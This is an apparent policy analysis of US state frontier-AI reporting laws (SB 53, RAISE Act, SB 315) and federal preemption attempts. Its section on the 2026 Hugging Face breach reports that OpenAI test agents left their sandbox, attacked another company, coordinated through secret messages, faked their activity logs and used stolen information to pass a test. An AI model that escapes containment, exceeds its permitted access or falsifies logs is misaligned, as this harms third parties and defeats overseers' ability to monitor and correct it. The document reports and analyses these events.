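Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The report goes to the Attorney General, the office that can sue, as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In New York, DIGIT only has to consider forwarding a report to the Attorney General. Sending reports directly to the Attorney General makes enforcement easier, but it may also encourage companies to have lawyers write them and keep them short.

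Illinois also resolves the doubt in California's text about whether a 24-hour notice of imminent danger replaces the ordinary report. New York kept the "subject to" wording that creates this doubt, but Illinois omits it, so its emergency agency and Attorney General should receive reports of even the most urgent incidents.

Most of the reporting duties begin in January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. SB 315's most distinctive requirement is that a large frontier developer hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in the United States.

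The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes away. The auditor writes and signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the strength of its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and Illinois does not license auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

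The state will learn less from these audits than the auditors will. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Both may request access to the report, but the Act lets the company redact that version too. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the Attorney General would know what to ask for in an investigation.

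The audit also covers only compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would examine how a company handles incidents to the extent that its framework describes this, but the Act doesn't direct the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company could pass by promising little and doing what it promised.

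Illinois's rules on internal use resemble California's more than New York's. Large developers send the emergency agency a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and officials must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets the agency and the Attorney General send critical incident reports to the federal government but doesn't mention sending the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticize such limits, arguing that internal assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security, where the federal government has most of the expertise. They write that the information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois."

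There is a reasonable case for some restriction, since a summary might describe a security weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and companies may write more candidly for a small audience. These are reasons for strict conditions on sharing, which Illinois already applies to incident reports. They don't justify letting officials forward a report after an incident without giving them clear authority to forward a warning before one.

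Illinois improves on California's protections for employees. Both states require an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) credits Illinois with them. Illinois's more useful protections cover reports made outside the company. SB 315 protects safety staff who go directly to the state's emergency agency, whereas California's SB 53 does not list Cal OES among the protected recipients. Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This would cover an engineer outside the safety team, even if the danger broke no rule. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

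### The three laws compared

The table lists the reporting duties and the officials' powers. In all three states, both large and smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
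| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer specifies |
| Outside audits | Optional; large developers disclose evaluators' involvement | Optional; large developers disclose evaluators' involvement | Annual from 2028 |
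| Maximum penalty for reporting violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Express permission to share with federal bodies | Incident reports and covered employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports only |

Sending incident reports to a second or third state mostly duplicates the same information. The states define an incident the same way, and each requires little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. A company will probably write one report and send it to every state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. If they do, Cal OES might also receive its copy within 72 hours, though California law would not require it.

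The copies still have some value because the recipients can do different things with them. If Cal OES received a report and took no action, DIGIT could send its copy to CAISI, or Illinois's Attorney General could open an investigation. DIGIT could also use its rulemaking power to require a fuller account of the same event. But New York might receive no copy in some cases, because the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company could argue that this excludes an unreleased model that only its California staff use. SB 315 has no such clause for incident reports, although a court might reach a similar result by applying general limits on a state's power outside its borders.

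Beyond what California already collects, New York and Illinois require ownership filings, Illinois will receive redacted audit reports, and DIGIT may require more by rule. Of these, the audit reports are the most likely to reveal something about a company's conduct that it would not have volunteered.

### If one state's law fell

California's law is the only one of the three in force until January 1, 2027. If a court struck it down before then, no state would receive mandatory incident reports from frontier developers. After that date, New York and Illinois would still receive reports of the same kinds of incident, generally sooner than California does, and developers would still have to publish frameworks under the RAISE Act. Employees would probably lose the most, because SB 53's special protections would disappear and Illinois's may not cover people who work in California. California's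 general whistleblower law would still protect those workers when they reported a violation of law.

Without the RAISE Act, Illinois would still receive incident reports within 72 hours, and California and Illinois would both receive internal-use summaries. But no state would have express permission to send those summaries to a federal agency, or a broad power like DIGIT's to demand more information. If only SB 315 were preempted, the main loss would be its compulsory audits.

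Because the laws overlap, other states could still receive reports if one state stopped receiving them. But the laws also share a gap in their definition. A theft of model weights that hurt nobody would not have to be reported in New York, Illinois or California. The similar wording also creates a legal risk, because an argument that defeated one state's reporting duty could often be reused against the others.

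States could also stop receiving reports while all three laws remained in force. Each law lets developers follow a qualifying federal rule instead of its own, though a 15-day federal deadline would be hard to call substantially equivalent to the 72-hour deadline in New York or Illinois. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, but it gives broader relief, treating a developer that meets the federal standard as complying with the whole Act to that extent. If all three states accepted the same federal rule and a developer chose to follow it, California and Illinois would see its incident reports only if the federal agency shared them. New York would still receive them, because it requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy when it files with the federal agency.

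## What the state laws revealed about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents left their test environment without being told to and entered Hugging Face's systems. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so the breach tested only California's. Cal OES says OpenAI did not have to report it. The public learned about the breach mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI, researchers OpenAI gave access to and, later, an attorney general relying on laws much older than frontier AI.

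### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to learn of the intrusion, which it detected and stopped. Its engineers later recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and later said that five datasets were the only customer content the agents had reached.

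OpenAI publicly disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. It is less clear when OpenAI itself knew, which matters because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery. The company claims it recognized the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. But OpenAI has also acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, as Pho reported for Mission Local. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI could have noticed the activity without understanding it.

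OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI did not name them in that statement, so it is unclear which federal bodies, if any, heard from the company before July 21. California Attorney General Rob Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start."

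State officials began asking questions publicly in August. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California legislators held a hearing on August 10. Alabama, which has no frontier AI law, announced a subpoena on August 21 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

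The fullest technical accounts came out in late August, from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to activity from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, they described the agents' actions in detail but reported very little about OpenAI's own conduct.

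In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI then disclosed six more cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. By the time Bonta sued on November 16, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told his office about more than 80.

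### The breach under SB 53's four categories

In July, before most of these details were public, Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. They concluded that three of the four categories did not apply and that the fourth was arguable.

Nobody reported any injury from the breach, which rules out the category for stolen or altered weights.

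The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, conduct the catastrophic-risk category covers, but the harm fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

The loss-of-control category seems to fit the case because OpenAI has admitted to losing control, but it also requires death or bodily injury. Without such harm, a developer could repeatedly lose control of its agents and not have to report it to California under this category.

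The remaining category is deception, which applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit them, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

On the first condition, Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. This might be deception, or the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Pho's account of METR's August report, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is close to a textbook case of subverting monitoring, so the argument for deception is now considerably stronger than it was in July.

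The second condition probably holds too. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. That is narrower than KQED's account, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

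They thought the third condition was the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach with limited financial harm is far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. However, the agents evaded their developer's control and attacked a third party, two of the behaviors that SB 53 lists in defining catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description will make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk, though it could still reply that the risk of a breach had increased while the risk of a catastrophe had not.

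Cal OES took the narrower view. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its findings on the logs about two weeks later. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

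Snow's statement may matter more than the breach itself, because other developers now have an official statement that an attack by hundreds of agents on another company can fall below the threshold. The Attorney General enforces the Act and could disagree, but a court would probably hesitate to penalize a developer for agreeing with the office that receives the reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by their own agents that summer, and according to Pho, SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

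### What a report would have added

If OpenAI had decided that the deception category applied, and the deadline ran from July 21, its report would have been due by August 5, two weeks after the company told the public about the breach. The report would have needed little more than the date and a short explanation.

Arnold and Llerena list the questions that such a report would leave open. How hard was the test environment to escape? What instructions and incentives did the agents have? How long did OpenAI take to notice, and had it seen similar incidents? How soon did it warn Hugging Face? When would it resume testing, and with what new safeguards? Cal OES could have asked all of these questions, but OpenAI would have had no duty to answer.

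SB 53's internal-use summaries might have given Cal OES useful information before July if OpenAI had assessed the danger of running these models without their usual safeguards. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

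The public parts of the law were a little more useful to outsiders. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in February and complained again in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If that is right, the missing assessments are a clearer breach of SB 53 than the unreported attack, because the law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

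A reporting law also can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know. If OpenAI really learned of the attack from Hugging Face, even a 24-hour deadline would not have gotten California a report until after the intrusion was over. An earlier warning would have required better monitoring at OpenAI, for which SB 53 sets no standard.

### Bonta's investigation and the older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, says he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. These are general laws, and most apply equally to companies outside the AI industry.

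Bonta also had an agreement with OpenAI whose obligations do not depend on SB 53. In October 2025 the company was converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would still control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which Bonta would not object to the conversion. According to Shopifreaks, these included binding security commitments and an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. A federal law that preempted state AI statutes would probably not cancel commitments a company had made by contract, though a broadly worded one might stop the state from enforcing them. The agreement binds only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

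Bonta served the subpoena at the end of September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The complaint describes the answers as "a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. But his office did obtain an admission of more than 80 losses of control during testing, which no state reporting law had produced. More than 50 of these incidents had not appeared in OpenAI's public reports. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

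In his nuisance and unfair-competition suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports.

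Bonta is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times as large. The lawsuit is more valuable as a source of information, because a plaintiff can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Both take time, and a judge may keep much of the material confidential.

Preemption aimed at state AI laws would probably leave most of this intact. The Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute do not mention AI, and a clause that displaced state rules on frontier developers would not ordinarily reach them. Alabama's subpoena shows that a state can investigate without a frontier statute. However, the Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" practices, which lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, and any such claim based on SB 53 would fail if SB 53 were preempted. OpenAI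 could also argue that an order telling it how to test its models is in effect AI regulation. A broad federal clause might reach such an order, and even without one a court could find a conflict with federal objectives, as the Supreme Court did in *Geier*.

General powers have a more basic weakness as a way for government to learn about incidents, because an attorney general uses them after learning that something has gone wrong. Bonta could ask about the breach because Hugging Face had noticed it and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. If neither company had spoken, he would have had little reason to send a subpoena.

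### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to keep models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

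The proposal addresses a gap, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI's quoted request is for monitoring and does not include a wider duty to report to the state. If legislators adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would know more about its agents, but Cal OES might not.

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI had changed its mind. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Engadget's reference to its opposition that year fits that bill better than SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* is more cautious, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented regulation without naming the bill, and calling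 the later request a change of emphasis. OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and it later supported the New York and Illinois laws. "Reversal" fairly describes the change in its attitude to state regulation generally but is a little strong for SB 53.

Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and those protections eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this sounded to him like normal federalism. The approach still leaves room for preemption, since a national standard could replace the state laws it grew out of.

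Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway. The objection would be weaker if the monitoring duty applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's heavier duties do.

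State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that more work remained. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several triggers for state involvement. This is hard to check because no agency ever applied SB 1047. The audits it required might have exposed weak test environments earlier, but Wiener was running for Congress that autumn and had an obvious interest in making the case for SB 1047.

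California's legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*. No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed. Newsom did sign SB 813, the framework for independent safety assessments, which its sponsor presented as a response to federal inaction, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

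### How much there was to lose

Supporters of preemption can argue that if Congress had displaced SB 53 in June, the public would have learned about the breach on the same dates and in almost the same detail. SB 53, the country's only frontier reporting law in force, produced no known report on the most serious AI incident of the year. Companies disclosed the breach, outside researchers examined it, and state attorneys general pursued it with powers that most preemption clauses would leave intact.

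That is largely right about July, but it is a weaker guide to what government would lose if the state laws were displaced later. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, and Cal OES may have learned things from its confidential summaries that outsiders cannot see. The New York and Illinois laws would not have lowered the threshold, because they use the same definition, but New York's DIGIT may add reporting requirements by rule. After the breach, Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated," and his officials have since proposed extending it to a range of loss-of-control incidents. Under such a rule, California might have received dozens of reports from OpenAI instead of learning the total from an investigation. A federal moratorium or ceiling would block that extension as well as the current law.

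State legislators might not use their power to widen a law. SB 53's threshold was high partly because business opposition had narrowed the bill, and the same pressure could return once attention to the breach fades. Congress could also write a better definition than California's. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of California's delegation who had opposed SB 1047, told Pho they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna said it was better to regulate at the federal level. But if Congress bars states from acting before it has written that definition, a similar breach could go unreported for the same reason, and no state could amend its law in response.

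## The 2025 moratorium that the Senate rejected

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. No state had a frontier reporting law at the time. California's SB 53 was still a bill, and New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act. House Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. They used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in practice.

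### The House text

For ten years from enactment, Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed such laws but were unlikely to adopt rules they could not enforce.

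The text had two exceptions. One let states enforce any provision to the extent that violating it "carries a criminal penalty." The other covered laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as licensing and reporting. Such a law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The text listed several kinds of substantive requirement, including design, documentation and civil liability, and added a catch-all for any "other requirement."

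Supporters said the moratorium left generally applicable laws alone. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* made this argument about the Senate's version. The House wording doesn't quite achieve this, because it joins the conditions of the second exception with "and". On a literal reading, even a general consumer protection law would qualify only if its main purpose was to facilitate AI. A court could avoid that result by deciding that a consumer protection law does not regulate AI models and so needs no exception.

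The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems with commercial AI. The section imposed no duties on AI developers, so the department could have bought more AI without learning more about how companies make it.

### The Senate version and the vote

The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the Senate, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if they are mainly about policy rather than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore released a text on June 5 that tied the moratorium to federal grants under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. It also dropped the exception for criminal laws. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* reproduces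 the text.

According to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption* (2025), that first version would still have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the pause more explicitly to BEAD funding, which the package would increase by $500 million.

Senators and advocates disagreed about how much a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz's committee said that only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million would have to agree to the pause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Axios (2025) that the wording applied to the whole $42 billion program and let the administration rescind existing grants.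 Split equally among 50 states, the $500 million comes to $10 million each and the $42 billion to $840 million each. California might have given up $10 million to keep enforcing SB 53, but giving up $840 million would have been much harder.

In late June Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led Republican criticism of the moratorium. It shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on subjects such as child online safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Exempt laws still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* attacked that phrase as a gift to social media companies. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the text did not seem to protect the laws its drafters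 meant to exempt. The listed subjects did not include safety reporting, and News From The States reported that the compromise still barred laws regulating AI models.

Blackburn then abandoned her compromise, saying it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." She and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike section 40012, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 on July 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep the provision, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Even Cruz voted to remove it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Trump signed the Act on July 4 without the moratorium.

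Cruz's vote suggests that the margin overstates how many senators opposed the idea. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of reconciliation. Still, opposition before the vote was broad and, according to Inside Privacy, included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that month that the loss of Republican support could deter lawmakers from reviving the proposal soon.

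### The attempt to use the defense bill

The Senate's rejection deterred the moratorium's supporters for about two months. On September 16 Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives, a stand-alone bill that included a temporary moratorium. According to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, in November. Trump publicly backed the idea the next day and called for a single federal standard. Congress passes the defense bill every year, so a disputed provision has a better chance inside it than alone.

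By then SB 53 was about six weeks from taking effect, so preemption threatened an enacted frontier reporting law. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Congress passed it in December without a moratorium, and Trump turned to an executive order.

### SB 53 under the House text

If the Senate had accepted the House text, the moratorium would have run until July 2035. Newsom could still have signed SB 53, as he did three months after the vote, but California could not have enforced most of it.

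The moratorium would most clearly have blocked SB 53's duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. They apply only to AI developers, and the House text names "documentation" among the requirements states could not impose. California could have argued that SB 53 regulates companies, not models. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, gave that distinction little weight in analyzing AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. He judged that the moratorium would "likely" void AB 2013, and Cantwell listed it among the laws that states could no longer enforce. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would probably have become unenforceable too, although the Attorney General could still have tried to sue over deception under the Unfair Competition Law.

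The moratorium would also have blocked California from enforcing SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. The exception for generally applicable laws would not have covered the duty, because it is an "other requirement" that no comparable non-AI system faces. The exception for criminal laws would not have covered it either, because SB 53 relies on civil penalties. But if California had amended SB 53 to make failing to report an incident a crime, the House text would have let the state enforce the duty through criminal prosecution.

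California's best argument would have been for keeping the confidential summaries about internal use. The moratorium covered models "entered into interstate commerce," and a model that never leaves its developer arguably has not entered commerce. Haykel relied on the same phrase when he concluded that laws governing state agencies' own use of AI would probably survive. A developer would have answered that it has staff and data centers in several states and builds the model to make money nationally. California's argument would also have weakened once the developer released the model. A court could have ruled either way on models that stayed internal, and California's argument might also have preserved the duty to report incidents involving them. Cal OES could then have kept its right to information about unreleased models but lost its right to incident reports on models that millions of people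 used.

Under a ban on enforcement, Cal OES could still have run its portal and accepted reports from willing companies, and developers could have kept publishing frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project could still have compared OpenAI's conduct with the company's published framework. But California could not have penalized a mismatch under SB 53, and a developer that published nothing would have faced no consequence.

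California would probably have challenged the moratorium in court, with a reasonable case. The House text addressed only state and local governments, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court holding that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite against laws that simply forbid states to legislate. The moratorium's defenders could have answered that it gave developers a right to operate free of state AI regulation, much as the 1978 deregulation did for airlines. But airlines, unlike frontier developers, were still regulated under a federal scheme.

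### What US authorities could require in mid-2025

In July 2025 no standing state or federal rule required a frontier developer to report a safety incident, publish a safety framework or describe its unreleased models. The federal survey under Executive Order 14110 had ended in January. CAISI evaluated models for national security risks, but only with the companies' agreement. The President could have used the Defense Production Act to order a new survey, and attorneys general, Congress and some federal agencies could subpoena information they knew to ask for.

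The House text would have left all of those federal powers in place without requiring anyone to use them, and its ten-year ban did not depend on the federal government adopting its own rules. Trump's December order did call for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models. But *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found in June 2026 that the Commission had not begun, because it was waiting for an overdue Commerce Department evaluation of state laws. Under the House text, an official who wanted to compel a report about a frontier model that summer would have had roughly the same tools as a year earlier.

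### The supporters' case

Supporters mostly argued that AI companies could not operate under many conflicting state rules. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with 50 sets of regulation, according to PBS News. The National Association of Manufacturers made the same complaint in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, later counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

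Those totals are a poor measure of how much state laws conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024 dealt with narrow subjects. Twenty-two states had banned the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had imposed broad requirements on developers. Its governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, nevertheless supported the moratorium, and his spokesman told IAPP that it would give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution."

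The complaint about conflicting state rules is serious when the rules govern how a model must behave, because a developer can't easily train one version for Colorado and another for Texas. Reporting is different because a company can send one report to Cal OES and another to New York without changing the model. The reporting laws that states later passed share a definition of an incident, and a company can meet all their deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Still, a state could someday adopt a very different definition, and each additional recipient makes a leak of sensitive security information more likely. The risk of leaks is a reason to have a single recipient, but the House text didn't provide one.

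Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio based his case on the Constitution's commerce power. "AI doesn't understand state borders," he told reporters, arguing that Congress should set the rules (Fortune, 2025). Fu and Phillips-Robins partly agree. Large models are expensive to develop but relatively cheap to offer to each new customer, so companies serve a national market and one state's rules can impose costs on everyone else. That is a good argument against state design standards. But a confidential report to Cal OES does not change the product that people in Ohio use, and a published framework gives Ohio's officials free information. SB 53 comes closest to regulating design by requiring large developers to comply with frameworks that they write themselves.

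In November 2025, four months after the Senate vote, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is additional tax revenue. Wagener reasons that businesses would adopt AI faster without state rules, which would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and the group's members have an interest in the result.

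Even if those assumptions are right, the figure has little to do with frontier reporting. A hospital or bank might delay buying an AI tool because of rules on automated decisions, such as Colorado's, but a requirement that OpenAI tell Cal OES about a loss of control gives it no obvious reason to delay. The paperwork falls on a handful of companies, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. Reporting laws could still slow adoption if they led states to impose stricter rules, but the later rules would cause that slowdown.

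Polis's argument about giving Congress time supports keeping state incident reporting. The reports could show Congress which failures occur, so stopping them would leave it with less evidence for writing the national rule.

### The opponents' case

Opponents talked most about people AI might harm directly. Parents of children who had died from online harms asked senators to remove the provision, and Blackburn's objections concerned children and performers. Haykel found that the definitions were broad enough to threaten laws on social media feeds and data privacy. These arguments were about rules for the use and design of AI. A narrower moratorium could have exempted those rules and still blocked every frontier reporting duty, so the 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of whether senators wanted states to receive such reports.

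The length of the ban matters more for reporting. The Center for American Progress observed that modern large language models did not exist a decade earlier. A fixed rule about what developers must report would probably become outdated too, but legislators could amend it. The House text would have barred states from enforcing even a better definition of an incident until 2035.

The strongest objection to the moratorium is that the House text offered no federal rule to replace the state ones. Congress has usually provided one for earlier technologies. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has overridden state laws on new technology mainly to prevent conflicting state rules, to stop any one state from imposing its preferences on the whole country, and to use federal expertise.

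Their example of a single state prompting a federal law is particularly close to SB 53 because it concerns disclosure. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Other states were considering similar rules, and many experts thought the labels would confuse shoppers about a product that posed no additional risk. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a law that barred state labeling requirements and replaced them with a much weaker federal disclosure standard. Congress kept some disclosure rule even when it overrode a state rule that many experts considered misguided.

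States have little authority over nuclear safety, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. The same reasoning supports moving AI reports from state emergency offices to a federal agency with the expertise to interpret them. The moratorium would not have done that.

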